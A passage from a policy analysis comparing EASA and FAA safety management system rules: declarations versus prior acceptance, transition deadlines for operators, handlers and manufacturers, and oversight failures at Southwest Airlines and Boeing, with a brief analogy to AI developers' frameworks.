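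ORO.DEC.100 does not require the operator to wait for the letter before flying. EASA recommends a longer lead time in one case, landings in poor visibility with a vision system that shows the pilots a sensor image of the runway. The operator still isn't applying for permission, but should declare these landings at least 60 days ahead so that the authority has time to do its checks and find any problem before the first one.

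Declared operators still need a management system, because ORO.GEN.200 applies to them too. The North Macedonian authority expects a complex operator to have a full management system and a non-complex operator to have checklists and documented processes. Under EASA's sample checklist for compliance monitoring, a small operator can check as few as five flight plans and, where relevant, five load sheets. On the form used by the Danish authority, Trafikstyrelsen, operators that conform to a recognised industry standard also name the certification body and give the date of its last audit. That gives the authority some outside evidence about an operator it has not examined, but only if the operator has chosen to be audited.

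After acknowledging a declaration, the authority must oversee the operator. EASA restated, in a proposal to tidy up the rule, that the authority must verify the continued compliance of declared organisations as well as certified ones. An inspector who finds that an operator has departed from its declaration in a way that seriously endangers flight safety must issue a level 1 finding, the more serious of the two levels. Refusing the authority access to the premises also counts as level 1 under the UK CAA's *ARO.GEN.350 Findings and corrective actions*. EASA's draft revision requires the authority to respond to level 1 findings with immediate action to prohibit or limit the operator's activities, so a declared operator could be stopped from flying even though it has no certificate to revoke.

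This is the closest that European aviation comes to the AI Office's receipt of a Framework. In both cases the organisation may start before any official has judged its system. The aviation authority, however, has to check the form and reply, and it holds a signed statement of compliance that it can enforce. The EU also does not let operators that sell seats to the public use this route. A company jet usually carries people who work for the company or know its owner. An AI developer looks more like an airline in this respect, because the people exposed to a failure of a widely used model may have no connection with its developer.

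### Ground handlers

The EU will soon use declarations for work that does affect airline passengers. New rules will require companies that load baggage, refuel aircraft or remove ice from wings to declare their activity. They will submit their declarations between March 2027 and March 2028, according to a training firm's summary, Sofema Aviation Services' *EASA Ground Handling Organisations Declaration* (2025). Full compliance becomes mandatory at the end of that period, except for a few provisions that follow as late as 2031. Each company will have to describe its services at each aerodrome, its SMS, and its arrangements for training and maintenance. The authority will acknowledge the declaration but will not approve the company.

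The regional airline's baggage contractor will therefore have an SMS that no authority had to accept before it started work. The airline provides a second check. Under EASA's AMCs, airlines should already include contracted safety work in their own safety management and compliance monitoring. From 27 March 2028, an airline should also make sure that any handler it uses at an EU aerodrome covered by these rules operates under a declaration. The airline may pay an independent auditor to examine the contractor, but it remains responsible for the result. The EU can use a light procedure for handlers partly because the certified airlines that use them also oversee their work.

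### How existing organisations came under the rules

A new applicant has to comply with the SMS requirements before it gets a certificate. Thousands of European companies already held certificates when the EU extended those requirements to their part of the industry, and the EU gave the companies in each part about two years to comply.

| Organisations | New rules applied from | Time to correct findings ended |
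|---|---|---|
| Continuing-airworthiness management | 24 March 2020 | 24 March 2022, after an extension |
| Maintenance (Regulation (EU) 2021/1963) | 2 December 2022 | 2 December 2024 |
| Design and production (Regulations (EU) 2022/201 and 2022/203) | 7 March 2023 | 7 March 2025 |

The European Commission's 2021 regulation required maintenance companies to comply from the first day it applied, but gave them longer to correct findings. An authority normally gives a company a few months at most to correct a finding, unless it agrees to an extension. EASA's *Guide for compliance with Part-145 upon Regulation (EU) 2021/1963* (2022) calls findings against the new requirements "transition findings", and companies had until 2 December 2024 to correct them. The authority could therefore record that a repair station had no SMS while the station continued to work legally.

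If any of these findings were still open after the deadline, the authority had to revoke, limit or suspend the certificate, in whole or in part. The provision, as quoted by Sofema Aviation Services, uses the word "shall", so the authority could not extend the deadline instead. It could still choose how severe to be, for example by limiting a company's work rather than closing it.

Companies had to act well before then. EASA, which certifies many repair stations outside the EU, set 2 June 2024 as the default date for the organisations it oversees to correct the findings, according to Sofema Aviation Services. This left EASA six months to assess the results. From 2 December 2023, it also would not process a company's application for a change until the company had submitted an acceptable SMS package. A repair station that wanted to start working on a new engine type therefore needed to submit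 its SMS a year before its certificate was at risk. Companies applying for their first certificate had no transition period and had to comply from 2 December 2022.

The standard for keeping a certificate was fairly low. Sofema Online's *What Are the Implications of Introducing a Safety Management System* reports that a maintenance company had to show that its system was "present" and "suitable", the first two of the four levels described earlier. Regulators did not expect the SMS to be fully operating and effective by the end of the transition. In December 2024, an airline could tell from a valid maintenance certificate that the repair station had a reasonable design for an SMS, but not whether mechanics were reporting anything.

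EASA took a similar approach to design organisations. In slides on its internal policy, EASA lists stages of SMS maturity and the maturity it expects before it closes a finding or approves a significant change to an organisation. The policy is meant to help EASA's team leaders assess companies consistently and in proportion to their size. EASA describes it as an evolving document, so companies assessed at different times may have faced somewhat different expectations.

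### EASA's assessment tool

An authority can judge these levels with EASA's *Management System Assessment Tool*, which experts from industry and the authorities developed together. EASA intends it mainly for initial certification and continuing oversight, but companies may also use it to assess themselves or their subcontractors. EASA published the second edition on 1 September 2023 (Masson, 2023, *EASA publishes Management System Assessment Tool Edition 2.0*).

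For each feature of a management system, the tool gives the inspector short descriptions, or "word pictures", of what "present", "operating" and "effective" look like. The earlier edition, EASA's *Management System Assessment Tool* (2017), has none for "suitable", because EASA considered that level "impossible to define for all types and sizes of organisations". The company has to decide what suits it and justify this to the authority, which assesses the justification. Inspectors therefore had the least written guidance on "suitable", one of the two levels a repair station needed to keep its certificate.

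The higher levels matter more in later inspections. In EASA's draft revision of the air operations rules, the authority plans its oversight of a certified organisation in cycles of up to 24 months. It can extend the cycle to 36 months if the organisation has demonstrated an effective management system, shown that it controls its changes, had no level 1 findings and corrected its other findings on time. It can extend the cycle to a maximum of 48 months if the organisation also has an approved system for continuously reporting its safety performance and compliance to the authority. The authority can shorten the cycle if the organisation's safety performance gets worse. So an airline whose staff weren't using its hazard reporting form when it was certified has a practical reason to get them to use it.

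## How the FAA moved from acceptance to declarations

The FAA used to make a separate decision about each airline's SMS, whereas European authorities judge an SMS as part of their decision on a certificate. Under the first version of Part 5, from 2015, an airline had to get an implementation plan approved and then submit the finished system for acceptance. In 2024 the FAA extended Part 5 to charter companies, air-tour operators and manufacturers, and dropped the acceptance step. It still assesses the SMS of a company applying for its first operating certificate, and it still approves manufacturers' plans, so the change mainly affects companies that were already flying.

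### An approved plan and an accepted system

In 2010 Congress told the FAA to require SMSs at airlines and to issue a final rule by 30 July 2012. The final rule, *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015), came out on 8 January 2015, about two and a half years late. It covered only companies operating under Part 121, the rules for scheduled airlines and other operators of large aircraft. There were 90 such companies in January 2012, and a third of them had ten aeroplanes or fewer.

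The rule took effect on 9 March 2015 and gave existing airlines three years to comply. Each airline had to submit an implementation plan by 9 September 2015, which could build on programmes it already ran, such as internal audits, and had to have the plan approved by the FAA by 9 March 2016. It then had to submit its SMS for acceptance and have a system acceptable to the FAA by 9 March 2018. (One paragraph of the rule gives 8 January 2018 instead, but only the March date matches the three years that the FAA said it was allowing.) New airlines had to demonstrate an acceptable SMS as part of their application.

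The 2024 rule refers to airlines that already had an SMS "acceptable to the FAA." That phrase is a little less vague than it looks, because the 2015 rule had required those airlines to submit their systems.

It is harder to establish how closely inspectors looked. Under the FAA handbook as it stood in 2020, approval and acceptance followed the same general process. The inspector was to explain what the company had to submit, return the submission if it was incomplete, and otherwise analyze it in detail. A demonstration followed if the subject needed one. Only the last step differed, because an inspector could accept a submission without replying to it. Under this process, inspectors should have reviewed an accepted SMS as thoroughly as an approved one, but acceptance could leave less evidence that they had done so.

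### Why the plan needed approval and the system did not

Pinnacle Airlines objected to the approval of plans. It argued that airlines change constantly, and that an airline with an approved plan would have to wait for the FAA whenever it wanted to revise the plan. The FAA agreed with this reasoning for the SMS but not for the plan. It considered acceptance enough for the SMS because it wanted airlines to be able to adjust their systems as problems came up. If every change had needed approval, an airline might have had to wait for the FAA before improving its hazard report form. The FAA wanted firmer control over the plan because the plan was there to make sure that the airline built a proper system on time.

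Other commenters doubted that the FAA could review 90 plans consistently. FedEx suggested that the FAA limit its review to three months or simply accept the plans. Several commenters pointed out that the proposal set deadlines for airlines but not for the FAA. The FAA responded by giving itself until March 2016 to approve the plans, six months after they were due. An airline could miss this deadline because the FAA was slow, but the rule set out no consequence for the FAA.

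By January 2012, 72 of the roughly 90 airlines had joined a voluntary pilot project, and 17 had completed plans that the FAA had validated. Writing a plan and getting it approved had taken about a year on average. On the day it published the rule, the FAA also issued *Safety Management Systems (SMS)* (2015), a notice instructing its staff on how to approve the plans. Airlines could use free FAA software to show inspectors a draft and get comments online, and they could appeal decisions about their SMS.

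The main benefit for an airline was probably the timing. The FAA owed the airline an official answer about a year into a three-year project, while it could still change its plans easily. An airline that had misunderstood what the FAA meant by risk assessment would have found out in 2016 rather than at its first inspection after 2018.

### The routes since 2024

Congress also prompted the second version. In 2020, after the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, it ordered the FAA to require SMSs at companies that both design and manufacture aircraft, engines or propellers. The FAA explains in the preamble to its 2024 amendment of the Code of Federal Regulations that it added, at its own discretion, the charter and commuter operators that fly under Part 135, commercial air-tour operators, and some other manufacturers. Air-tour operators hold a letter of authorisation instead of an airline certificate.

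The FAA left out repair stations, although it acknowledged that Annex 19 covers maintenance organisations and that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, had recommended including them. It said it was still collecting data on whether the benefits would justify the costs. A European repair station could lose its certificate after December 2024 for lacking an SMS, but Part 5 does not require US repair stations to have one.

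The current Code of Federal Regulations has several routes, depending on what the company does and whether it was already doing it on 28 May 2024.

| Organisation | What it gives the FAA | What the FAA decides beforehand | When the SMS must be in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing airlines | Evidence of compliance, on request | Nothing | Revisions by 28 May 2025 |
| Existing charter and air-tour operators | A declaration of compliance | Nothing | 28 May 2027 |
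| New airlines, charter operators and air-tour operators | Evidence of an SMS during the application | Whether the SMS complies, as part of the decision on the application | Before the certificate or letter of authorisation |
| Existing manufacturers | An implementation plan, by 28 November 2024 | Whether to approve the plan | 28 May 2027 |
| Manufacturers applying for a production certificate | An implementation plan, during certification | Whether to approve the plan, although the certificate waits only for its submission | 36 months after submitting the plan |

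A new charter company with two aircraft therefore has to satisfy the FAA about its SMS before it carries a passenger. An established competitor with fifty aircraft can keep flying while it builds an SMS and after it declares that the system complies. The FAA can consult the established company's safety record, which partly justifies the difference, but the company built that record while an SMS was not mandatory.

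### Why the FAA dropped acceptance for airlines

The FAA's January 2023 proposal would have kept acceptance. Existing airlines would have had 12 months to revise their systems and submit the revisions for the FAA to accept.

These revisions were fairly small. An airline had to adopt a code of ethics that puts safety first, and state that employees can report hazards without fear of reprisal. It had to consider its connections with other organisations when it analysed a system. It also had to tell those organisations about hazards they could address, investigate hazards that outsiders reported, and keep records of these communications. In 2015 the FAA had only recommended that an airline warn an airport about a hazard there.

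In the preamble to the final rule, the FAA said that it would check the revisions with its existing oversight methods and tools. Airlines already had to produce evidence of compliance on request, so the FAA saw no need for a separate requirement in the Code of Federal Regulations to submit the changes. The FAA also said that dropping acceptance would align existing airlines with new applicants, charter companies and air-tour operators, none of which would need acceptance. *Significant Changes to Part 5* (2024), the FAA's summary for industry, repeats this second reason.

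The point about existing oversight is persuasive for a package this small, because airlines had already submitted their whole systems under the 2015 rule and an inspector can check for a code of ethics on the next visit. But the FAA can always inspect later, so the same argument would justify dropping almost any prior review. An acceptance requirement also makes some failures easy to detect. The FAA told its inspectors in 2017 that a company that uses something without submitting it for a required review may be breaking the rules even if it is acceptable. If an airline ignored the 2025 deadline, the FAA could have noticed the missing submission under the original proposal, but under the final rule it has to inspect the airline to find out.

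The consistency argument is weaker. New airlines have no separate acceptance step, but the FAA assesses their SMS before granting the certificate. The FAA had proposed that new applicants also submit a signed statement of compliance, but dropped this because it would be examining their systems anyway. Existing airlines, by contrast, can put SMS revisions into use before the FAA has examined them. Their procedure now resembles the one the FAA created for existing charter operators in the same rule.

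The FAA's instructions to inspectors were unclear at first. The FAA's *Interim Guidance Based on the Amendments to Title 14* (2025) took effect on 28 May 2025, the day of the airlines' deadline, and still told airlines to submit revisions "for FAA acceptance". Six weeks later, the FAA's *SMS Implementation for 14 CFR Parts 121 and 135 Certificate Holders* (2025), a chapter of the inspectors' handbook, told inspectors that they did not have to evaluate the design of a revision and would instead look at it during normal surveillance. The regulation contained no acceptance step at either date, but an airline that relied on the interim guidance could reasonably have expected an answer from the FAA.

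### The charter industry's request for phases

Existing charter and air-tour operators went straight to declarations. The FAA proposed to give them 24 months to build an SMS, and industry groups asked for between 36 and 60 months. Five commenters, including the National Air Transportation Association and the air ambulance service LifeFlight of Maine, wanted the FAA to phase in the requirements instead.

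They worried that operators would be unable to consult the FAA before it began judging their systems. A company might work on an SMS for two years, believe that it complied, and then learn from an inspector that it did not. Phases would also have given inspectors time to get used to SMSs. Other commenters described understaffed local FAA offices and inspectors who interpreted the same guidance differently.

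The FAA extended the period to 36 months but rejected phases. It said that the extra year would help with the lack of consultation, that both it and the industry had learned a lot about SMSs since 2015, and that operators could contact it for help. On staffing, it said that it was training inspectors, had updated their guidance and expected to reach out to industry.

An extra year gives a small company more time to read the guidance or hire a consultant, but the company may still not know whether its interpretation is right. In 2016, the FAA had to give an airline a decision on its plan. A charter company can ask its inspector for advice, but the rule does not require the FAA to look at a draft or to answer by any date.

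Commenters also proposed that the FAA authorise consultants or other designees to work on SMSs, and that it approve vendors' services in advance. The FAA declined both proposals, and would not treat certification by another body as a substitute for meeting Part 5. A charter company may pay someone to design its SMS and run parts of it, but the company remains responsible for the system's compliance.

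The FAA did not cite its workload as a reason for using declarations, but it was very probably one. The 2015 rule involved about 90 airlines, most of them already in a pilot project. *Not Just a Date on the Calendar* (Rodrigues, 2026), an opinion piece in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, reports that about 1,848 charter operators and several hundred air-tour operators have to declare by May 2027. Reviewing each operator's plan and then its system would have meant more than twenty times as many decisions as under the 2015 rule.

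### What happens when a declaration arrives

A declaration can fit on one page. The FAA's *SMS Implementation for 14 CFR Parts 121 and 135 Certificate Holders* (2026), the current version of the handbook chapter, requires the company's name, certificate number and address, and a statement that the company has developed and implemented an SMS that meets Part 5. The accountable executive or another senior manager signs the declaration. The company does not have to attach its SMS manual, and even if it does attach the manual, the inspector does not have to evaluate the design at that point.

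The inspector acknowledges receipt of the declaration, files it as a permanent record and updates the company's entry in the FAA's oversight database. The update involves ticking a box for the declaration, ticking another if one person does everything at the company, and entering the accountable executive's name. The inspector then approves the database entry, but the handbook states that acknowledging a declaration does not amount to approving or accepting the SMS. It adds that FAA approval or acceptance of a company manual containing SMS procedures does not count as acceptance of the SMS either.

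The FAA has thus ruled out tacit acceptance, which its general procedures allow elsewhere. A charter company can't cite the FAA's silence, or even its acknowledgement, as evidence that its system is good enough. ICAO requires an international charter operator's SMS to be acceptable to the State, and the FAA can establish this only through later inspections.

Some companies give up a form of FAA recognition when they declare. The FAA has long run a voluntary programme for organisations that wanted an SMS before the law required one, and sent participants a letter of acknowledgement. A charter company's letter remains valid until 28 May 2027 or until the company revises its SMS and files a declaration, whichever comes first. Flexjet, which sells shares in private aircraft, joined the voluntary programme in 2021 and had filed its declaration by January 2025. AIN presented the filing as proof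 of compliance in its headline, *Flexjet Meets FAA’s SMS Rule Far Ahead of 2027 Deadline* (2025). The filing records Flexjet's own judgement, though its claim may well be sound, since it also held safety ratings from outside bodies.

According to the FAA notice of May 2025, ticking the box adds questions about all four components of an SMS to the inspector's plan for that company. The FAA has also added questions about risk management and assurance to its other inspections of most charter companies, so an inspector looking at maintenance, for example, should also ask how the company controls risk there.

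The FAA's preamble uses an imaginary air-tour company with two helicopters and four pilots to show what there might be to inspect. One pilot reports a new power line, without visibility markers, across a canyon on the tour route. The company phones the power company and learns that the line is half an inch thick and that nobody knows when the markers will arrive. The tour company judges that hitting the line would be catastrophic and, on its current route, likely. It moves the route, gives each pilot a memo, and tracks later flights to check that they stay clear. It can keep all these records in a notebook.

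An inspector who visits this company can read the notebook, ask the pilots whether they received the memo, and compare the flight tracks with the new route. An inspector who reviewed the company's SMS at a desk before it came into use would have had little of this evidence. For very small operators, this is a good argument for checking the system once it is running, but it holds only if someone goes to check.

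There is no special procedure for withdrawing the declaration if the inspector finds that the company has no notebook, or has one that nobody has opened since the declaration. Slides by Cox and Hosey (2025) for an industry symposium reproduce the FAA's advice that it will handle deficiencies through its existing compliance methods.

In a May 2025 notice, the FAA told local offices to inspect all four SMS components at every air-tour operator within 24 months of the operator's declaration, but it set no similar deadline for charter operators. Offices were to prioritise air-tour operators by risk, considering factors such as past accidents, high staff turnover or rapid growth. The notice was due to lapse in May 2026, and the current handbook refers inspectors to the FAA's national work programme for surveillance of new air-tour operators. If the 24-month limit still applies, an air-tour company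 that declares on the last permitted day could wait until May 2029 for the FAA to finish examining its SMS.

### Manufacturers and airports still submit plans

For manufacturers, the FAA kept the first half of the 2015 procedure. A manufacturer writes a summary of its organisation's processes, products, working environment, staff and facilities, and bases an implementation plan on it. The plan explains which new or existing procedures the manufacturer will use to meet each part of the rule, and the manufacturer submits it for approval. Existing manufacturers had until 28 November 2024 to submit their plans. They have until 28 May 2027 to put the SMS into operation, and they do not need the FAA to accept it.

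The FAA originally proposed requiring existing manufacturers to finish by the end of 2025. Pratt & Whitney, Gulfstream and others asked for more time. EASA pointed out that the proposed dates were close to Europe's own deadline of March 2025, and warned that a delay could leave the US and European systems misaligned. The FAA sided with the manufacturers, so US companies got more than two years longer than European ones.

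A company that wants to start manufacturing faces an easier first SMS requirement than one that wants to start flying. To mass-produce an aircraft, engine or propeller, it needs a production certificate and either a type certificate for the design or a licence to use one. Commenters on the 2024 rule asked whether the company would need a working SMS before getting the production certificate. The FAA replied that Part 5 requires the company only to submit its implementation plan first. The company then has 36 months to implement the SMS. The plan still needs approval, but the FAA can issue the certificate before the plan is approved.

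A new manufacturer could therefore build and deliver aircraft for almost three years before its SMS had to work. It would still have to meet the FAA's other requirements for design and production, which are passengers' main protection against defective aircraft. A new US airline buying those aircraft would need a functioning SMS before its first flight, and a manufacturer applying for its first approval in Europe would have to meet the SMS requirements from the start.

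The FAA also changed when the deadline period starts. It had proposed to give new applicants 12 months from the approval of their plan, so a slow review would have delayed the deadline. The 36 months now start when the company submits the plan. If the FAA took a year to reject an inadequate plan, the company would have two years left to correct it and build the system.

Companies that hold both a type certificate and a production certificate for the same product must also send the FAA a summary every six months of the confidential reports they have received from employees. Congress required this in the 2020 law. Several commenters feared that employees would report less if they thought a regulator might scrutinise them. MARPA, an association of parts manufacturers, added that it was unclear what the FAA was supposed to do with the summaries. The FAA receives them without having to decide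 anything about them, and MARPA's objection applies to any rule under which a regulator collects safety documents in this way. The FAA can still use the summaries to choose what to inspect.

Airports have their own SMS rule, in Part 139. The FAA kept it separate because running an airport differs from running an airline, although both rules follow the same ICAO framework. Covered airports must also submit an implementation plan for approval. Some have up to five years to complete the work, and commenters on the charter rule cited this when they asked for more time.

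The FAA has kept plan approval for manufacturers and airports but left it out for charter companies. One likely reason is that there are far fewer manufacturers and certificated airports to review. Another possible reason is that a weakness in a manufacturer's SMS can affect every aircraft of a type, and a weakness in an airport's can affect every airline that lands there, whereas a weakness at a two-aircraft charter company mostly endangers its own passengers and crew.

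### Readiness for May 2027

In the autumn of 2026, the deadline for charter and air-tour operators was still 28 May 2027. The FAA kept that date in the June edition of its handbook, it was still in the regulation in August, and in September Rodrigues wrote about it as fixed.

The best available figures on readiness come from a small survey by Vertical Aviation International, a trade association for helicopter and similar operators, which received 77 responses. *VAI survey* (Hill, 2026) reported in June that just under half of respondents said they already complied, and about a quarter had only just started or had not started at all. Respondents to this kind of survey tend to be the more engaged members, so the industry as a whole may be further behind. The companies also assessed their own compliance, as they will in the declarations.

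An organisation new to SMSs needs six to 12 months to implement one, according to Business Aviation Insider (2026). On that estimate, a company starting from nothing had to begin by late November 2026. Companies that had barely started in June could therefore still have finished on time, though some would have had little time to spare. The magazine also reports that 54% of charter operators have two aircraft or fewer. AVweb's *VAI Survey Highlights Gaps In Readiness For 2027 SMS Mandate* describes smaller operators as short of resources, unsure what steps to take and often dependent on consultants.

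This creates a temptation to buy a manual, change the name on the cover and sign the declaration. Amanda Ferraro, who runs a safety consultancy, warns in Business Aviation Insider that the FAA will check whether a company follows its own manual, and that oversight begins as soon as the company files its declaration. Ferraro's business depends on companies taking SMSs seriously, but her warning is consistent with the FAA's guidance. A copied manual could describe committee meetings and audits that a two-aircraft company has never held, and an inspector could discover this by asking for the minutes.

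Operators have a different worry about those inspections, which is that local offices will reach different judgements. JDA Solutions' *FAA’s new approach for SMS implementation of Part 135 carriers* reports that people at a safety summit for charter companies still expected this after an FAA manager and an inspector acted out a conversation between an inspector and an operator to show how the agency would gauge the maturity of SMS. A declaration postpones the problem, because every operator makes the same statement and receives the same acknowledgement. The differences will show once inspectors examine the systems, and by then the operators will have been relying on their own interpretations for months or years.

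## What happened at organisations whose SMS had been accepted

An airline that went through the FAA's 2015 procedure at least learned whether the agency thought its SMS was good enough. US government investigators have looked closely at two companies whose SMS the FAA had accepted, Southwest Airlines and Boeing. In both cases, however, the FAA did little after acceptance to find out how the company was using its SMS.

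### Southwest Airlines

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Transportation (DOT) audits the FAA, which is part of the same department. It began examining the FAA's oversight of Southwest after a hotline complaint in early 2018 and an accident that April, when an engine failed on Flight 1380, debris broke into the cabin and a passenger died. Its report, *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines’ Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020), is based on 18 months of work. The auditors compared the FAA's actions with the agency's own rules and guidance, analysed flight data, and interviewed airline staff, unions and FAA officials.

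The auditors give no date for the FAA's acceptance of Southwest's SMS. Part 5 required airlines to have an acceptable system by March 2018, so the FAA had probably accepted Southwest's by about then. Senior FAA managers told the auditors that the local office was not ready to oversee an SMS at that point, because the agency had rushed implementation and training to meet the rule's deadlines.

The auditors' longest example is Southwest's baggage counts. Ground staff counted bags by hand and passed the count to a gate agent, who typed it into a computer for the pilots. An aircraft's weight and balance affect how it takes off and lands, so pilots need accurate figures. In January 2018, the FAA learned that Southwest's figures were often wrong. Southwest agreed with the FAA to check a quarter of its daily flights, investigate any error of more than 300 pounds (136 kg), and report errors of more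 than 1,500 pounds (680 kg) through a voluntary disclosure programme. Between March 2018 and July 2019, Southwest made more than 4,000 errors of at least 300 pounds. The largest error in each month ranged from just under 3,000 pounds to nearly 7,000.

The 1,500-pound threshold came from Southwest, which had argued in an analysis submitted to the FAA that smaller errors did not affect safety. The FAA did not accept the threshold as a definition of "accurate", but used it to decide which errors the airline had to report. The disclosure programme is meant for violations that have stopped, but the principal inspector let the errors continue under it on the grounds that Southwest had rated them a low risk. Part 5 does not allow an airline to use its SMS in place of complying with other rules, yet the inspector used Southwest's risk assessment as a reason not to enforce one of them.

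Something similar happened with 88 used aircraft that Southwest bought between 2014 and 2018, mostly from foreign airlines. Private representatives who approve aircraft on the FAA's behalf had cleared 71 of them on the same day as the repair station's inspection, although the process normally takes three to four weeks. When Southwest reviewed the paperwork in 2018, it found 360 major repairs it had not known about. By October 2019, it had physically inspected 39 of the aircraft and found undocumented, non-conforming or unverifiable repairs on 24. The FAA let the other 49 keep flying, again because Southwest considered the risk low. Many of the original approvals are weak evidence about Southwest's SMS, because the FAA accepted it only around 2018. The decision to let the 49 aircraft keep flying is more relevant, because by then the FAA was relying on the airline's own system for managing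 risk.

Two other cases show more directly that FAA inspectors were not checking Southwest's risk assessments. In the first, Southwest proposed major changes to its pilot training to meet new requirements on recovering from stalls and bounced landings. Part 5 required a risk assessment for such changes, but Southwest had not done one, and the inspectors approved the changes without asking for it. In the second, in February 2019, a Southwest crew tried three times to land in gusting wind at Bradley International Airport in Connecticut, and both wings hit the runway. The FAA later recommended that the airline consider including gusts in its wind limits. It did not know that Southwest had already assessed the gusts, the wind shear and the loss of control, and had concluded that none of them was a hazard.

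An inspector could have found either problem by asking for a document. The FAA had given its inspectors no guidance on evaluating an airline's risk assessments or judging its safety culture. Of the 46 FAA oversight staff the auditors interviewed, 28 were worried about the culture at Southwest. One said that whatever the airline put on paper "never seems to get done the way they wrote it". But when Southwest applied to start flying to Hawaii, FAA managers said they could not consider such concerns because the airline met the technical requirements.

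The FAA agreed with all 11 of the auditors' recommendations, including one to write the missing guidance. It admitted that the local office had sometimes not followed existing guidance, and had already replaced the office's leadership in June 2019. It was less worried than the auditors about the baggage errors, which it said had rarely made a significant difference to how an aircraft was loaded. It also said that any of the used aircraft that had not had the full inspection by 31 January 2020 would be grounded.

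Southwest said it had fixed the problems with its weight data and rejected what it called "unsubstantiated references" to its safety culture, according to Claims Journal's *FAA’s Oversight of Southwest Airlines Slammed by Watchdog* (2020). The airline has a point about culture, since much of the auditors' evidence consists of the opinions of FAA officials, some of whom were in a long-running conflict with the company. But the finding that a risk assessment for pilot training was missing does not depend on those opinions.

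Two years later, the FAA's internal investigators reported on four whistleblowers' complaints about the same office. Their report, which the Department of Transportation (2022) sent to the federal agency that handles such complaints, upheld most of them, but it relied heavily on the 2020 audit and so is only partly independent confirmation. Its new findings concern a programme that protects employees from enforcement if their reports are accepted. A committee of company, union and FAA representatives decided which pilots' reports to accept. The investigators found that the company and the union pressed for quick acceptance, and that the committee sometimes held back difficult cases until a more lenient FAA representative was available. The committee also accepted reports about events such as the Bradley landing before the official investigations had finished.

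### What the FAA had accepted at Boeing

Boeing was never keen on mandatory SMSs. When the FAA asked manufacturers for their views in 2009, Boeing replied that it embraced the principles but expected the benefits for its own safety and compliance "to be small". Its main concern was that new rules might disrupt its existing safety systems.

No regulation required Boeing to have an SMS until 2024, but a December 2015 settlement with the FAA committed Boeing to having one. The settlement resolved 13 enforcement investigations into alleged quality and certification lapses. In 2017 the FAA set up a voluntary programme to assess manufacturers' SMSs against Part 5 or an industry standard, and it accepted Boeing's SMS under this programme in 2020.

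The acceptance covered Boeing Commercial Airplanes, the part of the company that makes airliners. According to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, it meant that the unit had implemented an SMS that met the intent of Part 5, the industry standard and ICAO's Annex 19. The National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB's) *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) includes a more modest account from the FAA adviser who had helped Boeing develop the system. The adviser says that the FAA accepted the SMS because it established the necessary processes and procedures, and that Boeing was still working towards a mature programme. On the four-level scale, that amounts to "present" and perhaps "suitable".

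Official accounts differ on when Boeing's SMS began operating. The NTSB writes that the FAA accepted the SMS in December 2020 and that it became operational in June 2021. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) says that the FAA approved Boeing's SMS manual in 2020 and audited the system in June 2021, six months after Boeing implemented it. The system had either not started running or barely started when the FAA accepted it, so the FAA could not have had much evidence of how it worked in practice.

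The June 2021 audit found no non-compliances but suggested improvements, such as letting suppliers contribute information about risks, explaining to staff why the company had taken safety actions, and removing contradictory language about how Boeing would treat employees who admitted mistakes. The FAA carried out no further formal reviews of the SMS before the Inspector General's report came out in October 2024.

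This was partly because the system was voluntary. An FAA manager told the NTSB that the agency had no guidance on overseeing a programme that no regulation required. None of the FAA inspectors the NTSB interviewed had been trained to oversee an SMS. The FAA had assessed and recognised Boeing's system but had made no arrangements for checking it afterwards. An outsider who learned in 2022 that Boeing had an FAA-accepted SMS would probably have assumed that such arrangements existed.

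### The expert panel's review

After the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety management. The FAA selected the panel, which worked from March 2023 to February 2024. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys, and conducted more than 250 interviews at Boeing and the FAA. They made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

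The panel found that Boeing's written procedures reflected the ICAO and FAA frameworks, which partly supports the FAA's acceptance decision. But many employees could not explain what the SMS was for or what they were supposed to do in it. The panel thought the documents had been written mainly to comply with the requirements, and that they were too complicated and changed too often. When Boeing revised its main SMS manual between 2022 and 2023, its only description of the changes was "Major Rewrite". Boeing measured its SMS training by counting how many employees had completed it, not by testing what they had learned.

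Boeing had concentrated on risk management and, to some extent, safety policy, while the other parts of its SMS lagged behind. Most employees preferred to report problems to their manager rather than through Speak Up, the official reporting system, and some distrusted its anonymity. Managers did not consistently pass these reports into the SMS. A manager could also end up investigating a report from their own chain of command, which made some employees hesitate to report problems.

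Employees also doubted that the SMS would last. Many understood that it was not supposed to disturb Boeing's older safety processes, which is close to what the company had asked of the FAA in 2009. As a result, two sets of safety processes ran side by side. For example, the DOT Office of Inspector General found that Boeing handled factory problems in a manufacturing quality system that did not connect to the SMS. The 2015 settlement had called for an integrated system that would learn from such problems.

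The panel did see some progress. Boeing's training had become more practical each year. Groups of employees were also learning SMS principles and passing them on to colleagues, and this scheme was working well enough for the panel to recommend expanding it. The review has limits, though. The panel relied mainly on qualitative methods, and confidentiality agreements prevented it from publishing Boeing's proprietary information, so readers cannot check much of the underlying evidence. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. If this affected their answers, it probably made them more favourable to the company.

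### The door plug

While the panel was at work, employees at Boeing's factory in Renton, near Seattle, were building a 737-9 for Alaska Airlines. In September 2023, someone removed four bolts and opened a door plug, which fills an unused exit, so that a contractor could repair some rivets. Boeing's procedures required a removal record, which would have triggered an inspection once the plug was back in place. Nobody created the record, and someone closed the plug without the bolts. On 5 January 2024, the plug blew out as the aircraft climbed through about 14,830 feet. Eight people had minor injuries.

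Boeing already knew that it had a problem with removals. Its instruction on when to create a record ran to more than 50 pages and contained more exceptions than cases that required one. Boeing had substantively revised the instruction 11 times in ten years. Between 2018 and 2023, it featured in 16 regulatory compliance issues, of which Boeing disclosed nine and the FAA found seven.

The SMS had picked this up too. In June 2023, about three months before the bolts came out, Boeing began a formal risk exercise on removals, partly because data showed recurring problems with the instruction. The exercise was still going on when the plug blew out. The NTSB concluded that the SMS "did not proactively identify the risk of the quality escape that occurred". That is a fair judgement about the missing bolts, but Boeing had identified the wider hazard and had been too slow to control it. Better reporting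 and data can help a company identify hazards it has missed, but controlling a known hazard means acting on the information it already has.

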